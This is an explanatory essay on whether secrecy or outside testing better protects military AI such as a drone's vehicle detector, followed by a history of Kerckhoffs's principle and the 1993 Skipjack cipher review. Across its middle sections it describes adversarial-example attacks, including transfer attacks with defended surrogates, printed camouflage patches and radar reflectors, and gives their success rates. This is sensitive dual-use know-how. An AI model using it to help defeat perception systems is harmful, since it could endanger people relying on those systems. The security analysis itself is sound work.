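# Secrecy or outside scrutiny: how best to find the flaws in military AI

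## What is kept secret about military AI, and who may test it?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to pick out vehicles in aerial video, steer ground robots and help operators aim weapons. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which engineers give a program many labelled examples and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. A program built this way can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail badly when somebody deliberately alters an input.

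Enemies have an obvious reason to exploit flaws in military AI, and governments respond in part with secrecy. The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025, and "the Pentagon" for short) classifies details of its weapons and sensors, and people who disclose them face criminal, civil or administrative penalties. The same rules shut out most of the academics, freelance hackers and rival firms who might have found a flaw first. Security specialists have distrusted this trade-off since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) grants that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder, but objects to relying on it as the main protection.

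There is little public evidence about the robustness of military AI, meaning how well a model keeps working when someone is trying to fool it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown", because nobody has demonstrated the known attacks in operational settings. The description appears on the web page for *SABER*, a DARPA programme to build a team that attacks such systems on their owners' behalf.

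### A vehicle detector on a drone

An invented example is a small reconnaissance drone that flies along a road and reports the vehicles on it. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA's call for bids, illustrates a similar drone with several sensors and a model that identifies targets from the air. DARPA expected the aircraft in its own trials to carry little besides optical and thermal cameras.

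Software cleans up each frame from the drone's camera and passes it to the detector, a neural network that marks regions of the picture and gives each one a score, such as 0.87 for "truck". If the score is above the developer's threshold, a box appears on the operator's screen, and the operator decides what to do. Back at base, engineers store the new footage, label some of it, retrain the network and load the new version onto the drone.

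The owner of such a system could hide any of the following:

- The sensors: which parts of the spectrum the cameras record, at what resolution and from what height.
- The architecture: how many layers the network has and how they connect.
- The weights: the numbers that training has set, often millions of them. Anyone who holds the weights and the architecture can run a copy of the detector.
- The training data: the pictures and their labels. They show which vehicles and landscapes the developer had footage of and, by omission, which ones the network has never processed.
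- The decision thresholds: how high a score must be before the operator gets an alert.
- The known flaws: conditions in which engineers have already watched the detector fail.
- The test results: how often it finds each type of vehicle, by range, weather and time of day.

An enemy who steals a model's weights still has to work out how to attack it. A list of known flaws saves much of that work, so it is the most dangerous item to lose, and also the one outside experts could add most to. The pipeline that supports the model matters too. Bastian (2025), the Army officer in charge of SABER, marked eight points where an attacker could interfere with such a pipeline, from staging scenes that end up in the training data to placing a misleading pattern where the camera will record it.

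Secrecy is never complete, because developers build on public parts. Dahlgren (2024), in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, points out that Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites run on operating systems derived from Linux, whose code anyone can read. Similarly, when a developer starts from a published network, much of the model's architecture is already public. Companies also keep commercial secrets. Dahlgren expects developers of large general-purpose models to refuse to hand over weights even to the contractors who maintain a military system, so the Pentagon's own testers can be denied information that no official has classified.

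### How classification works

*Executive Order 13526*, signed by President Obama in 2009, sets the rules for classifying such facts. An authorized official may classify information if the government owns, produces or controls it, if it falls into one of eight categories, and if the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security. Information is classified as Confidential if disclosure could cause damage, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. Officials who have significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and those who have significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one.

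Classification ordinarily lasts ten years, or up to twenty-five for sensitive material. That may be reasonable for a ship's hull, but a drone's engineers may have replaced its AI model's weights many times before the first set becomes public.

A person may see classified information only with a clearance (a favourable decision on eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" the particular information. Special access programmes restrict access further. The Secretary of Defense, or one of a few other senior officials, may create one after finding that the threat to specific information is exceptional and that the normal criteria for access are insufficient. The number of people with access must stay "reasonably small", and in extreme cases an agency head can bar everyone in the oversight office except its director.

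Controlled unclassified information (CUI) ranks below classified information, and the 2009 order does not cover it. No official has classified this material, but laws or government-wide policies still require agencies to protect it. It includes much of the technical data about military equipment, so outsiders can be refused access to a drone even if none of its documents are classified.

The order's list of categories of information that can be classified includes "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems", so an official may classify the detector's flaws. But the order also forbids officials to classify anything to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", or to spare a person or agency embarrassment.

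Suppose testers find that the detector misses trucks on snow and that the contractor never collected the winter footage it had promised. The blind spot is a vulnerability, and the missing footage is a management failure. Officials must mark which portions of a document are classified, so in principle one paragraph of the testers' report could be Secret and the next open. But anyone who reads that the contractor skipped the winter footage can guess the blind spot, so an official could fairly classify both. The order also lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts when together they reveal something that meets the standard. The ban on concealment restricts officials' motives for classifying, which are hard to check from outside.

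The order encourages authorised holders of information to challenge a classification they think improper, protects them from retribution, and lets them appeal to a panel drawn from several departments. A researcher without access can only request a declassification review, and the agency may refuse to confirm that the document exists if its existence is classified.

### Four levels of access

The attack most relevant to the drone is the adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model misreads it. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the altered input is similar to the original, but the model's prediction changes to one the attacker chose. For the drone, this could mean that the model draws no box on the screen around a truck that a human analyst would recognise at once. How easily an attacker can produce such an input depends partly on what they know, which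 researchers sort into levels.

- White-box access is access to the model's internals, the weights above all. Bastian (2022), in *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, gives two ways an enemy might get it: breaking into the code base, or working out which open-source elements the developers used.
- Gray-box access is partial knowledge. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, gives the examples of an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, or who has training data similar to the real set.
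- Black-box access means sending the model inputs and examining the outputs, with no sight of the internals. An enemy who captured a drone with its software locked would be in this position.
- Hidden-box access is less than that. The attacker cannot query the model at all and has only assumptions about it, for instance from watching where the drones fly and guessing what they look for.

Writers use these terms inconsistently. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the early research, applies "black box" to an attacker with no information about the model, which is roughly what Bastian calls hidden-box, and criticizes the many papers that use the term for varying amounts of partial access. A claim that an attack "works in the black-box setting" can therefore describe an enemy who has queried the drone's detector ten thousand times or one who has never had access to it. DARPA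 told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that its trials cover all four levels.

### The ladder of scrutiny

The same levels apply to testers. Several arrangements fall between a detector that only its makers examine and one that anybody can download. They differ in what testers can see and what they may say afterwards. A cleared outsider comes from outside the developing organisation, holds a security clearance and may see classified designs. A vetted tester has passed a background check but holds no clearance. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report.

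| Who tests | What they can see of the drone's detector | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own testers | Weights, training data, thresholds and earlier test results | What the developer and the Pentagon allow |
| Cleared outsiders | Classified material for which they have a need to know | Work that has passed a government review |
| Vetted testers | Unclassified parts, or a surrogate model (a stand-in that they study in place of the real one) | What their agreement with the owner allows |
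| Hunters in an open bounty | Whatever the owner exposes to them, usually inputs and outputs | What the programme's rules allow, often only after a fix |
| Anyone, after full publication | Everything the owner has released | Anything |

The developer's own staff can see the most of the system, but they are its least independent testers. If nobody at the company thought of snow while collecting the training data, there is a fair chance nobody will think of it while choosing the test images.

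Cleared outsiders bring that distance, but the clearance requirement limits who can take part. DARPA requires at least a Secret clearance for SABER's test events and expects the lead researcher on a bid to be a US citizen. A permanent resident may take part "in some capacity", but not in the parts that involve CUI or classified material, and a university with foreign staff has to keep them out of those parts. When a bidder proposed using a crowd of remote testers, with a cleared subset to carry out the attacks, DARPA replied that the work happens on site, "making distributed operations tough". Many researchers who study adversarial examples are foreign nationals or work at universities that expect them to publish. A SABER researcher may submit a paper only after DARPA has reviewed and approved it. The right to challenge a classification is of limited help, because the executive order excludes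 documents that a person must submit for review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement.

Vetted testing and open bounties let more people take part, but those people see less of the system. Their citizenship and employer matter less, but the owner has to find something they are allowed to test, such as a public website, an unclassified component, or a surrogate model trained on harmless pictures. Bounties usually go with coordinated disclosure, which Hall and colleagues describe as a private report to the owner followed by publication after a delay for repairs. Full disclosure makes every detail of an attack public immediately.

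"Full publication" is a matter of degree. Dahlgren describes a range from white papers and basic technical information to the release of weights, training data and code. If the drone's owner published the architecture and test results but withheld the weights, everyone, including the enemy, would have gray-box access.

### What the enemy knows and what the testers know

Secrecy affects at least two kinds of knowledge about a system, what an enemy knows and what its testers know, though people arguing about secrecy often treat them as one. An enemy who has only watched a drone from the ground has hidden-box access to its detector, while a cleared team in the developer's office may have white-box access to the same detector at the same time. Full publication raises the knowledge of both groups. Classification without outside review limits both, except for the developer's own staff. Cleared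 review aims to raise the testers' knowledge without raising the enemy's.

The difference also affects how to interpret a test. RAND, the policy research institute, used white-box attacks in much of its work on fooling the Pentagon's AI systems and called them "a best-case scenario for Red", Red being the enemy. A team that defeats the detector with the weights in hand has shown that a flaw exists, but not that an enemy without the weights could find or use it. DARPA similarly complains that academic research often assumes full white-box access and direct control of the input. In the agency's view, such results give an upper bound on what attacks can do, and whether attackers reach it in the field is an open question. SABER's organisers therefore give the team no weights before an attack, so it has to obtain them or manage without.

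A test with little access can also make a system look safer than it is. If a hidden-box team fails to fool the drone, its owner learns only that this team failed with the information and time it had. An enemy who later obtains the weights would start from a better position. Testers trying to find as many flaws as possible should probably have everything the developer has, while testers estimating today's risk need roughly what the enemy has, which means guessing what that is.

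A guess about what an attacker knows can go out of date quickly. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) says the Air Force will have to depend on cyber defences to keep attackers from getting its data or querying its models. Those defences can fail, and an enemy may shoot down a reconnaissance drone and recover the system on board. Review by people with security clearances also adds some risk, since each extra reader and each written list of flaws is another possible source of a leak.

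Classification still keeps the weights from researchers at home after an enemy has them. Under the executive order, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify anything. A foreign laboratory could then study the drone's detector for as long as it liked, while a university group in the drone maker's country would still need a clearance and a need to know.

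## How much does hiding a model's design protect it?

An enemy who knows nothing about the design of the drone's detector can still attack it. They train or download a surrogate model that does a similar job, alter a picture until the surrogate misreads it, and then try that picture on the real system. These transfer attacks often work because models that learn the same task tend to have similar weaknesses. Hiding the design therefore helps only to the extent that transfer attacks are less effective than attacks by someone who has the weights.

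Researchers have measured the protection from hiding a model's design mostly on public image classifiers, which give each picture a single label. Hiding the design adds little protection if the model hasn't been trained to resist attacks, because attackers can fool it whether or not they know the design, but it can help a lot if the model has had that training.

### Hiding whether the model is defended

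Developers usually defend a model by adversarial training, in which they alter training pictures so that the model misreads them, then teach it the right answers. A model trained this way resists attacks better but tends to make more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) asked whether an owner gains anything by hiding just the fact that a model is defended. They collected 190 public models and dropped nine that did not work with every attack. They used 18 of the remaining 181 as surrogates and the rest as targets, and ran nine published transfer attacks. Some of the models sort tiny pictures into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and others sort ordinary photographs into a thousand (ImageNet). On ImageNet the attacker could change each colour value by at most 4 steps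 out of 255, too little for a person to notice.

The attacks did better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended ImageNet models, attacks prepared on undefended surrogates added 33.21 percentage points of error, averaged over the nine attacks, while those prepared on a mid-ranking defended surrogate added 8.16. Against defended models, attacks prepared on undefended surrogates added 1.70 points, and those prepared on the defended surrogate added 4.22.

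The difference was larger for stronger attacks. VNI-FGSM, one of the strongest against defended models, added 1.67 points of error to defended ImageNet models when it used undefended surrogates and 8.07 points when it used a defended surrogate. The rise in the paper's table is nearly fivefold, but its text gives a factor of 3.86. On CIFAR-10, the error the attack added rose from 3.40 points to 17.19.

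The attacker's choice of defended surrogate made little difference. Fenaux and colleagues ranked the defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each of the ten to attack all the other defended models. Attacks built on more robust surrogates did not transfer consistently better. An enemy who learns only that the drone's detector is defended could therefore start from almost any defended model on a public leaderboard.

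Earlier benchmarks of transfer attacks used only undefended surrogates, so they made hidden, defended models look safer than they were. Fenaux and colleagues estimate that letting the attacker choose a defended surrogate multiplies the error the attack adds by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on ImageNet.

### What that secret is worth

To put a price on the secret, Fenaux and colleagues treated the contest as a game. The defender chooses whether to field a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker chooses which kind of surrogate to use. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, these are the percentages of pictures that the target gets wrong, including the ordinary mistakes it would have made anyway:

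| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses an undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Attacker uses a defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

The attacker wants a high number and the defender wants a low one. If the defender always fields a defended model, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and gets 36.41. The defender could lower that slightly, to 34.84, by switching to an undefended model, but an attacker who expected the switch would change surrogates too and get 58.16. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so each side does best by choosing at random with the right odds.

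Let *q* be the probability that the defender fields an undefended model. The attacker can expect:

- 58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) with an undefended surrogate
- 34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*) with a defended surrogate

The defender minimizes the larger of these two error rates by making them equal. This gives 23.32*q* = 6.40(1 − *q*), so *q* = 6.40 / 29.72, or 21.53%. Substituting *q* into either line gives an error rate of 36.07%. By the same reasoning, the attacker uses an undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time.

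A transparent defender announces its choice before the attacker moves. The attacker gets 58.16 points if the defender announces an undefended model and 36.41 if it announces a defended one, so the defender chooses the defended one. Transparency therefore gives the attacker an extra 36.41 − 36.07 = 0.34 points, or about 34 more mistakes in every 10,000 pictures.

A defender may have reason to use an undefended model because such models are more accurate on unaltered ImageNet pictures, where they were wrong 24.22% of the time, against 28.34% for defended ones. An attack made with a defended surrogate adds more error to the undefended model (10.62 points against 8.07), but the undefended model still has the lower total error. The defender gains from secrecy by sometimes using the more accurate but more fragile model while the attacker is prepared for the defended one.

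How much a defender loses by being transparent also depends on the game's rule that a transparent defender must announce a definite choice. A defender who published the odds and hid only the outcome of each draw would lose nothing, because at those odds the attacker earns 36.07 with either surrogate.

VNI-FGSM is fairly typical of the nine attacks. Transparency hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 points, and did not hurt it in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the defender lost 0.18 points on ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet tests targeted only 17 defended models, so a different selection could plausibly change figures this small.

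Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security, and their game supports that. But the 0.34-point figure measures the effect of disclosing a single yes-or-no fact. In both versions of the game, the attacker knows the task and has surrogates trained on the same dataset as the target, but doesn't learn the target's architecture, its weights or the kind of defence it uses. Fenaux and colleagues left white-box attacks out of the game, on the grounds that an owner can prevent them by keeping the model secret. The figure is therefore not evidence of how much security an owner would lose by publishing a whole design.

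### Attacks with and without the weights

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) comes closer to measuring how much hiding the whole design protects a model, because it reports white-box and other attacks on the same defended ImageNet models. The white-box test was AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that researchers use to rank defences. The others were ten transfer attacks and several attacks that query the target and adjust to its answers. An attack counts as successful when it changes the model's answer. The table covers a mid-sized network with ordinary adversarial training (ResNet-50) and a much larger one with a stronger defence (Swin-L).

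| What the attacker has | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| The weights (AutoAttack) | 43.84% | 25.98% |
| Queries only (Square, the best query attack) | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| An undefended surrogate only (best of ten attacks) | 2.92% | 1.14% |

On these figures, hiding the weights cuts the attacker's success by more than nine-tenths. But the attacker in the last row was badly prepared. When Djilani and colleagues switched to defended surrogates, the success rate of one transfer attack on Swin-L rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. Another attack, which combines several surrogates with queries to the target, rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, about half of AutoAttack's success rate with the weights. Its surrogates included a smaller model that the researchers who defended Swin-L had defended in the same way, so this attacker had in effect guessed the target's defence. Secrecy therefore seems to remove somewhere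 between half and nine-tenths of the attacker's success against a well-defended model, depending on how good the guess is.

Against a ResNet-50 without adversarial training, however, the best transfer attack succeeded 87% to 90% of the time, depending on the surrogate, without any access to the target. A white-box attack could have done only slightly better, so secrecy can have reduced the attacker's success by at most about a tenth.

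In these tests, an attacker who had all the weights of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled it 44% of the time, while an attacker who had no access to the undefended version fooled it about 90% of the time. If the drone's owner had to choose, adversarial training would offer much more protection than secrecy. The owner can do both, but the training would reduce accuracy on ordinary images somewhat.

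White-box tests were also a decent guide to how models hold up against weaker attackers. Models that resisted AutoAttack generally resisted the other attacks too, though the best models were hard to tell apart. The exception was a model that combined a defended network with an undefended one. It ranked second against AutoAttack, yet several transfer attacks worked better against it than against models with much older defences, probably because its undefended half had the same weaknesses as the attackers' undefended surrogates.

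Work on defences can also give attackers better tools. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 models and report that attacks built on adversarially trained models transfer better than attacks built on standard ones. Fenaux et al. and Djilani et al. found this only for defended targets. Against undefended targets, they found that attacks built on standard models did better, by an average of 25 and 35 points respectively. The strength of the training may explain the disagreement, since Djilani et al. used extremely robust surrogates and note that others have studied milder training. Defended models are available to download, so an enemy can use one as a surrogate.

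### RAND's ladder of knowledge

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to estimate for the Pentagon how much hiding each part of a model's design protects it. The RAND report is built around a hypothetical search for a valuable enemy vehicle. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small undefended network on CIFAR-10 until it labelled 73% of pictures correctly, then attacked it five times, using different information each time.

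| What the attacker knows | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy reduced the damage by ten points at most, and even the least-informed attacker made the model almost useless. RAND called this attacker "black-box", but "hidden-box" fits better because the attacker never queries the target. Knowing the weights added only two points for an attacker who already had the data and the architecture, which suggests that a developer who publishes those two gives up most of the protection secrecy offers. In another run, the team blurred the least-informed attacker's training pictures to mimic a different sensor, and the attack did only two points worse.

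All these results come from one small network that was weak even by 2022 standards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 pictures are so alike that the attacker's surrogate model may have been very similar to the target. They told the Pentagon to repeat the experiment on its own production models.

They also tried two defences that depend on secrecy. In one, the owner splits the training data, trains several models, uses one and keeps the others in reserve in case an enemy steals the first. Three models with a third of the data each had 10% to 12% accuracy against the ignorant attacker, compared with 18% for a single model with all the data, so splitting the data weakened the system against an enemy who had stolen nothing. In the other, the owner scrambles each picture in a secret way before the model processes it. This weakened the attacks regardless of what else the attacker knew,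 but it also cut the model's accuracy by 20%.

RAND advised denying adversaries information, above all the weights and the training data. In a footnote, however, it acknowledged that revealing such details gave the attacker only "minor attack advantages" in the experiment, and it said the Pentagon should weigh the cost of protecting them.

### Detectors, drones and radar

Classifiers are a poor stand-in for the drone's model, which has to find vehicles in a wide scene. An enemy on the ground also has to put something in front of the camera, since they cannot edit the pixels.

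Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested whether printed patterns could hide a Jeep from a camera drone flying at up to 400 feet. They gave the attacker full knowledge of three detectors. In digital tests the patterns cut detection to nearly zero. In the field they confused the detectors at some heights, but stopped working above roughly 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve them. The team estimated that an enemy would need patterns at least the size of football fields to fool an aircraft watching from much farther away. They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects posed less risk to the Pentagon than academic work implied.

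This attacker had everything that secrecy about the model is supposed to withhold, but the attack still failed because of the camera's height and resolution. In a physical attack, details of the sensor and the flight may therefore matter at least as much as the network's design, and an enemy can learn some of those details by watching the aircraft.

One of RAND's supporting arguments is weak. Zhang and colleagues calculated that even if a pattern fooled the detector 99% of the time, the detector would still spot a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames a second. The calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, as they acknowledge in a note. Successive frames of the same vehicle from the same angle look nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one frame is likely to work in the next.

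More recent work on overhead imagery also finds a difference between digital and real-world attacks, but a less reassuring one. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked a car detector with full knowledge of it. Their best digital arrangement reduced the detector's confidence by 85.51%. A different arrangement worked best in the real world, where it left the detector's score at roughly 20% to 34% of its normal level. That arrangement used a printed sheet that fits on a car roof, so its effect would presumably weaken with height, as RAND's did. Because Woo and Lee assumed an attacker with full knowledge, their results don't show how much hiding the detector would have helped.

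For detectors that the attacker has not seen, the evidence comes mainly from ground-level scenes. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* and other recent papers prepare a pattern on one detector and try it on others:

- *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) reports tests of camouflage across the YOLO family of detectors. Average precision, a standard score for detectors, fell by about 0.37 on average compared with plain reference patterns. The most resistant model lost 0.18, and some small models held up better than larger ones.
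- *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes patches that moved between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN, a detector with a quite different structure, in both directions.
- *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) covers patches made for Faster R-CNN and tried on other detectors. Patches made digitally changed the detectors' confidence by 39.1% on average, and patches made under physical conditions by 52.4%.

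An enemy who guesses the wrong kind of detector can still do damage, but how much depends on the detector attacked. A twofold difference between the average and the most resistant YOLO model is a good reason to test the deployed model itself instead of relying on results for similar models.

Radar results are just as uneven. Synthetic aperture radar makes pictures from radar echoes, even at night, and armed forces want AI to read them because people need special training to do it. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates an enemy who places metal reflectors near a vehicle so that a recognition model mislabels it. With one compact network as the surrogate, the attack fooled a different, unseen network 76.9% of the time, a higher rate than the white-box attacks in the same comparison. Attacks built on other surrogates worked less well on unseen models than on the surrogates themselves, and one target was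 the hardest to fool whichever surrogate was used. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) applies transfer attacks to nine models for cognitive radar, which adapts itself to the signals it receives, and reports success rates of 76.85% and 71.17% for its own method. Those nine models process radar signals rather than pictures, so the figures are little evidence of how well such attacks would work on the drone's camera.

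Some attacks work without knowledge of a model's design. In RAND's radar test, simulated reflectors at the centre of vehicles cut a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. Placing them there required no knowledge of the network, so keeping it secret would not have helped. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%.

The team found something similar with recorded speech. A speaker-recognition system identified 82% of speakers correctly. That fell to 70% under a sophisticated attack, 56% with added static and 32% with a slightly lower sampling rate. The comparison put the sophisticated attack at a disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues had prepared it against a transcription model and then tried it on a different kind of system. Still, keeping the model secret would not have protected it against the static.

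### What the benchmarks leave out

These experiments could overstate or understate the danger to the drone, but two differences suggest that they overstate it. First, Fenaux et al. and Djilani et al. let the attacker alter every pixel of a digital image. An enemy would have to break into the drone's systems to do that, and RAND notes that an intruder with that access could launch more destructive attacks. Second, the classifier studies count any wrong answer as a success, while the enemy on the road needs the drone's model to make one particular error, which is to draw no box around the truck.

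The classifier experiments probably also understate the value of secrecy, because attacker and defender draw on the same public pictures. An enemy attacking the drone would have to gather their own aerial footage of the right vehicles, and might do it badly. RAND's blurring test suggests that this would make the attack somewhat less effective, but a two-point difference on CIFAR-10 is thin evidence about a military dataset. None of these studies measures how much private training data weakens an attack, though those data may be the owner's most valuable secret. Keeping the data secret would help less if the developer had trained mostly on public satellite pictures.

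Field tests could narrow the uncertainty, but few have been done. DARPA notes that even the physical experiments took place under "relatively pristine control" compared with a battlefield. Its SABER trials cover all four levels of access, so they could in principle supply the missing comparison between them.

All of these estimates also assume that the design stays secret. An enemy may capture a drone or steal the weights. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that, for somebody who already has access to a network, ordinary cyber attacks on the AI are often more practical than adversarial examples. If the drone's developer started from a published model, the enemy may need neither theft nor capture. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2023), in *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, point out that attackers can prepare adversarial examples on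 their own copy of an open model and then use them on the target. An enemy may also probe the system and learn from its answers. In Djilani and colleagues' tests, this raised the success rate against the defended ResNet-50 from about 3% to 16% without any surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues expect owners to stop probing by limiting the number of queries, which is feasible for a model on the owner's server but much harder to enforce on a captured drone.

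## What does the history of secret and public ciphers show?

Cryptographers have argued about secret designs for much longer than AI researchers have, and they have a better historical record to draw on. A cipher is a method of scrambling messages so that only a sender and receiver who share a short secret value, called the key, can unscramble them. Some designers have kept the workings of their ciphers secret and others have published them, so in principle anyone can compare how well the two kinds have lasted. The US government did both with a cipher called Skipjack, letting five outside experts study the classified design in 1993 and releasing it to everyone in 1998.

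### Why only the key should be secret

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a military cipher. The second, the origin of Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

Kerckhoffs meant the secrecy of the material parts of the system, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines. With rare exceptions, only commanders-in-chief in the French army used ciphers at the time, but reformers wanted every general, regiment and outpost to have one. Kerckhoffs pointed out that if many people carried a secret table, the army could lose it in any engagement that one of them fought in, even if the junior officers were all loyal.

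Suppose each holder of the table has a 1% chance of losing their copy to the enemy during a campaign, independently of the others. If only the commander-in-chief has the table, it has a 99% chance of staying secret. With 100 holders, the chance falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and with 1,000 it is about 1 in 23,000. After a loss, the army has to design a new system and deliver it to everyone, whereas if only the key is secret, it just has to deliver a new key.

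Kerckhoffs's third requirement is that users can remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people quote the second requirement and often forget this one. Petitcolas (2023) reads the two together in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* as a rule that any security system should keep secrets to a minimum and make them easy to replace.

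A designer can also calculate how much protection a key gives, but not how long a secret table will stay secret. Skipjack's key had 80 bits, so there were 2⁸⁰ possible keys, about a million billion billion, and each extra bit would have doubled the number.

Kerckhoffs did not think changing keys could make up for a weak cipher. Some authorities said a battlefield cipher only had to hold for three or four hours, because orders go out of date and the army can change the key. He replied that some messages, such as those from a besieged town, matter for longer than that, and that an enemy who solves one message can immediately read all the others in the same key. He called the freedom to change keys a "deceptive advantage" that nobody should count on in a long campaign. His first requirement was that the cipher be indecipherable in practice.

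Designers can follow the principle without publishing anything. As Petitcolas defines it, they should *consider* everything except the key to be public, so an army could build a cipher to that standard and still classify it.

Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), parts of which had first appeared in a confidential report, made the same assumption, that "the enemy knows the system being used". Shannon gave two answers to the objection that real enemies often don't. The first is that uncertainty about the system can be counted as part of the key. If the enemy cannot tell which of three equally likely types of cipher produced a message, the key is in effect log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits longer. That is a small gain compared with the 24 bits that Skipjack added to the key length of its predecessor, the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

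Shannon's second answer covers entirely new systems, which an enemy could not include in a list of guesses. He called his assumption that the enemy knows the system pessimistic and therefore safe, but "in the long run realistic", since a designer must expect the enemy to find it out eventually.

### Five weeks with a secret cipher

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls with DES. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps and persuaded the company to switch to a new government chip, which became known as Clipper. The chip used Skipjack, a cipher designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). Its key escrow feature let the government keep a copy of each chip's key. At the start of a call, the chip sent a "law enforcement access field" containing the key for that call in a form that officials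 could unlock. The Clinton administration announced the plan in April 1993.

NSA classified Skipjack as Secret. Raymond Kammer, the deputy director of NIST, told the Senate's intelligence committee in *Statement of Raymond G. Kammer* (1993) that the details would stay classified so that nobody could build compatible devices without the access field. Academics in general could not review the cipher, but NIST had invited ten cryptographers to study it and report publicly. Four had accepted by 17 June, the date of his testimony, and five eventually took part.

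According to *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), the five reviewers met from 21 to 23 June at a research centre that did work for the government. There, Skipjack's designer explained every feature of the cipher, and the head of NSA's evaluation team went through the team's results. The reviewers then worked separately for about four weeks, met again for three days in July, and dated their report 28 July.

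Ernest Brickell specified a set of tests, and Dorothy Denning ran them at NSA with the help of its programmers, adding suggestions from Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford. Stephen Kent compared Skipjack with classified NSA ciphers he already knew. Walter Tuchman examined how well the chip would resist attempts to take it apart. David Maher worked on a method of assessing risk while continuing his job at AT&T, which involved putting the chip into the company's telephones. Because AT&T was about to sell the product, Maher was not fully independent, though the report listed all five reviewers' employers on its first page.

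An attacker can try to break a cipher by testing every key, called a brute-force attack, or by looking for a shortcut in the cipher's structure. Brickell and colleagues calculated that one processor of a Cray supercomputer, at 89,000 encryptions a second, would need more than 400 billion years to try every Skipjack key. A speculative machine made of 1.2 billion one-dollar chips could do it in a year. Nobody had publicly shown that they could break DES, which has a 56-bit key, by brute force. Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer, so the cost of computing would have to halve 24 times before breaking Skipjack cost as much as breaking DES did in 1993. Because that cost was halving about every eighteen months, they estimated that this would take 36 years.

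Shortcuts were harder to rule out. The reviewers acknowledged that a full evaluation would need "many man-years of effort", more than they had time for, so they concentrated on NSA's own evaluation. Dozens of people had tried to break Skipjack for NSA, many for at least a year. NSA had also used less experienced evaluators, who would not be biased by earlier approaches. When the evaluators found a property that resembled a known weakness, the designers removed it, even if it did not lead to an attack.

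The reviewers' own tests were modest. They checked that Skipjack's output looked random and did not correlate with the key or the message. They tested two keys that might have been weak, all zeros and all ones. They also checked for a symmetry that halves the work of a brute-force attack on DES, and did not find it. Denning examined whether Skipjack's structure was vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the results differ. She and the others concluded that this attack would be no faster than trying every key.

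The reviewers reported no significant risk of anyone breaking Skipjack by brute force within 30 to 40 years, or by a shortcut. They also said that its strength did not depend on secrecy, since they had assumed an attacker who knew the whole design. They accepted NSA's other arguments for secrecy, that publication would let people build devices without the access field and would reveal techniques used in ciphers for classified information.

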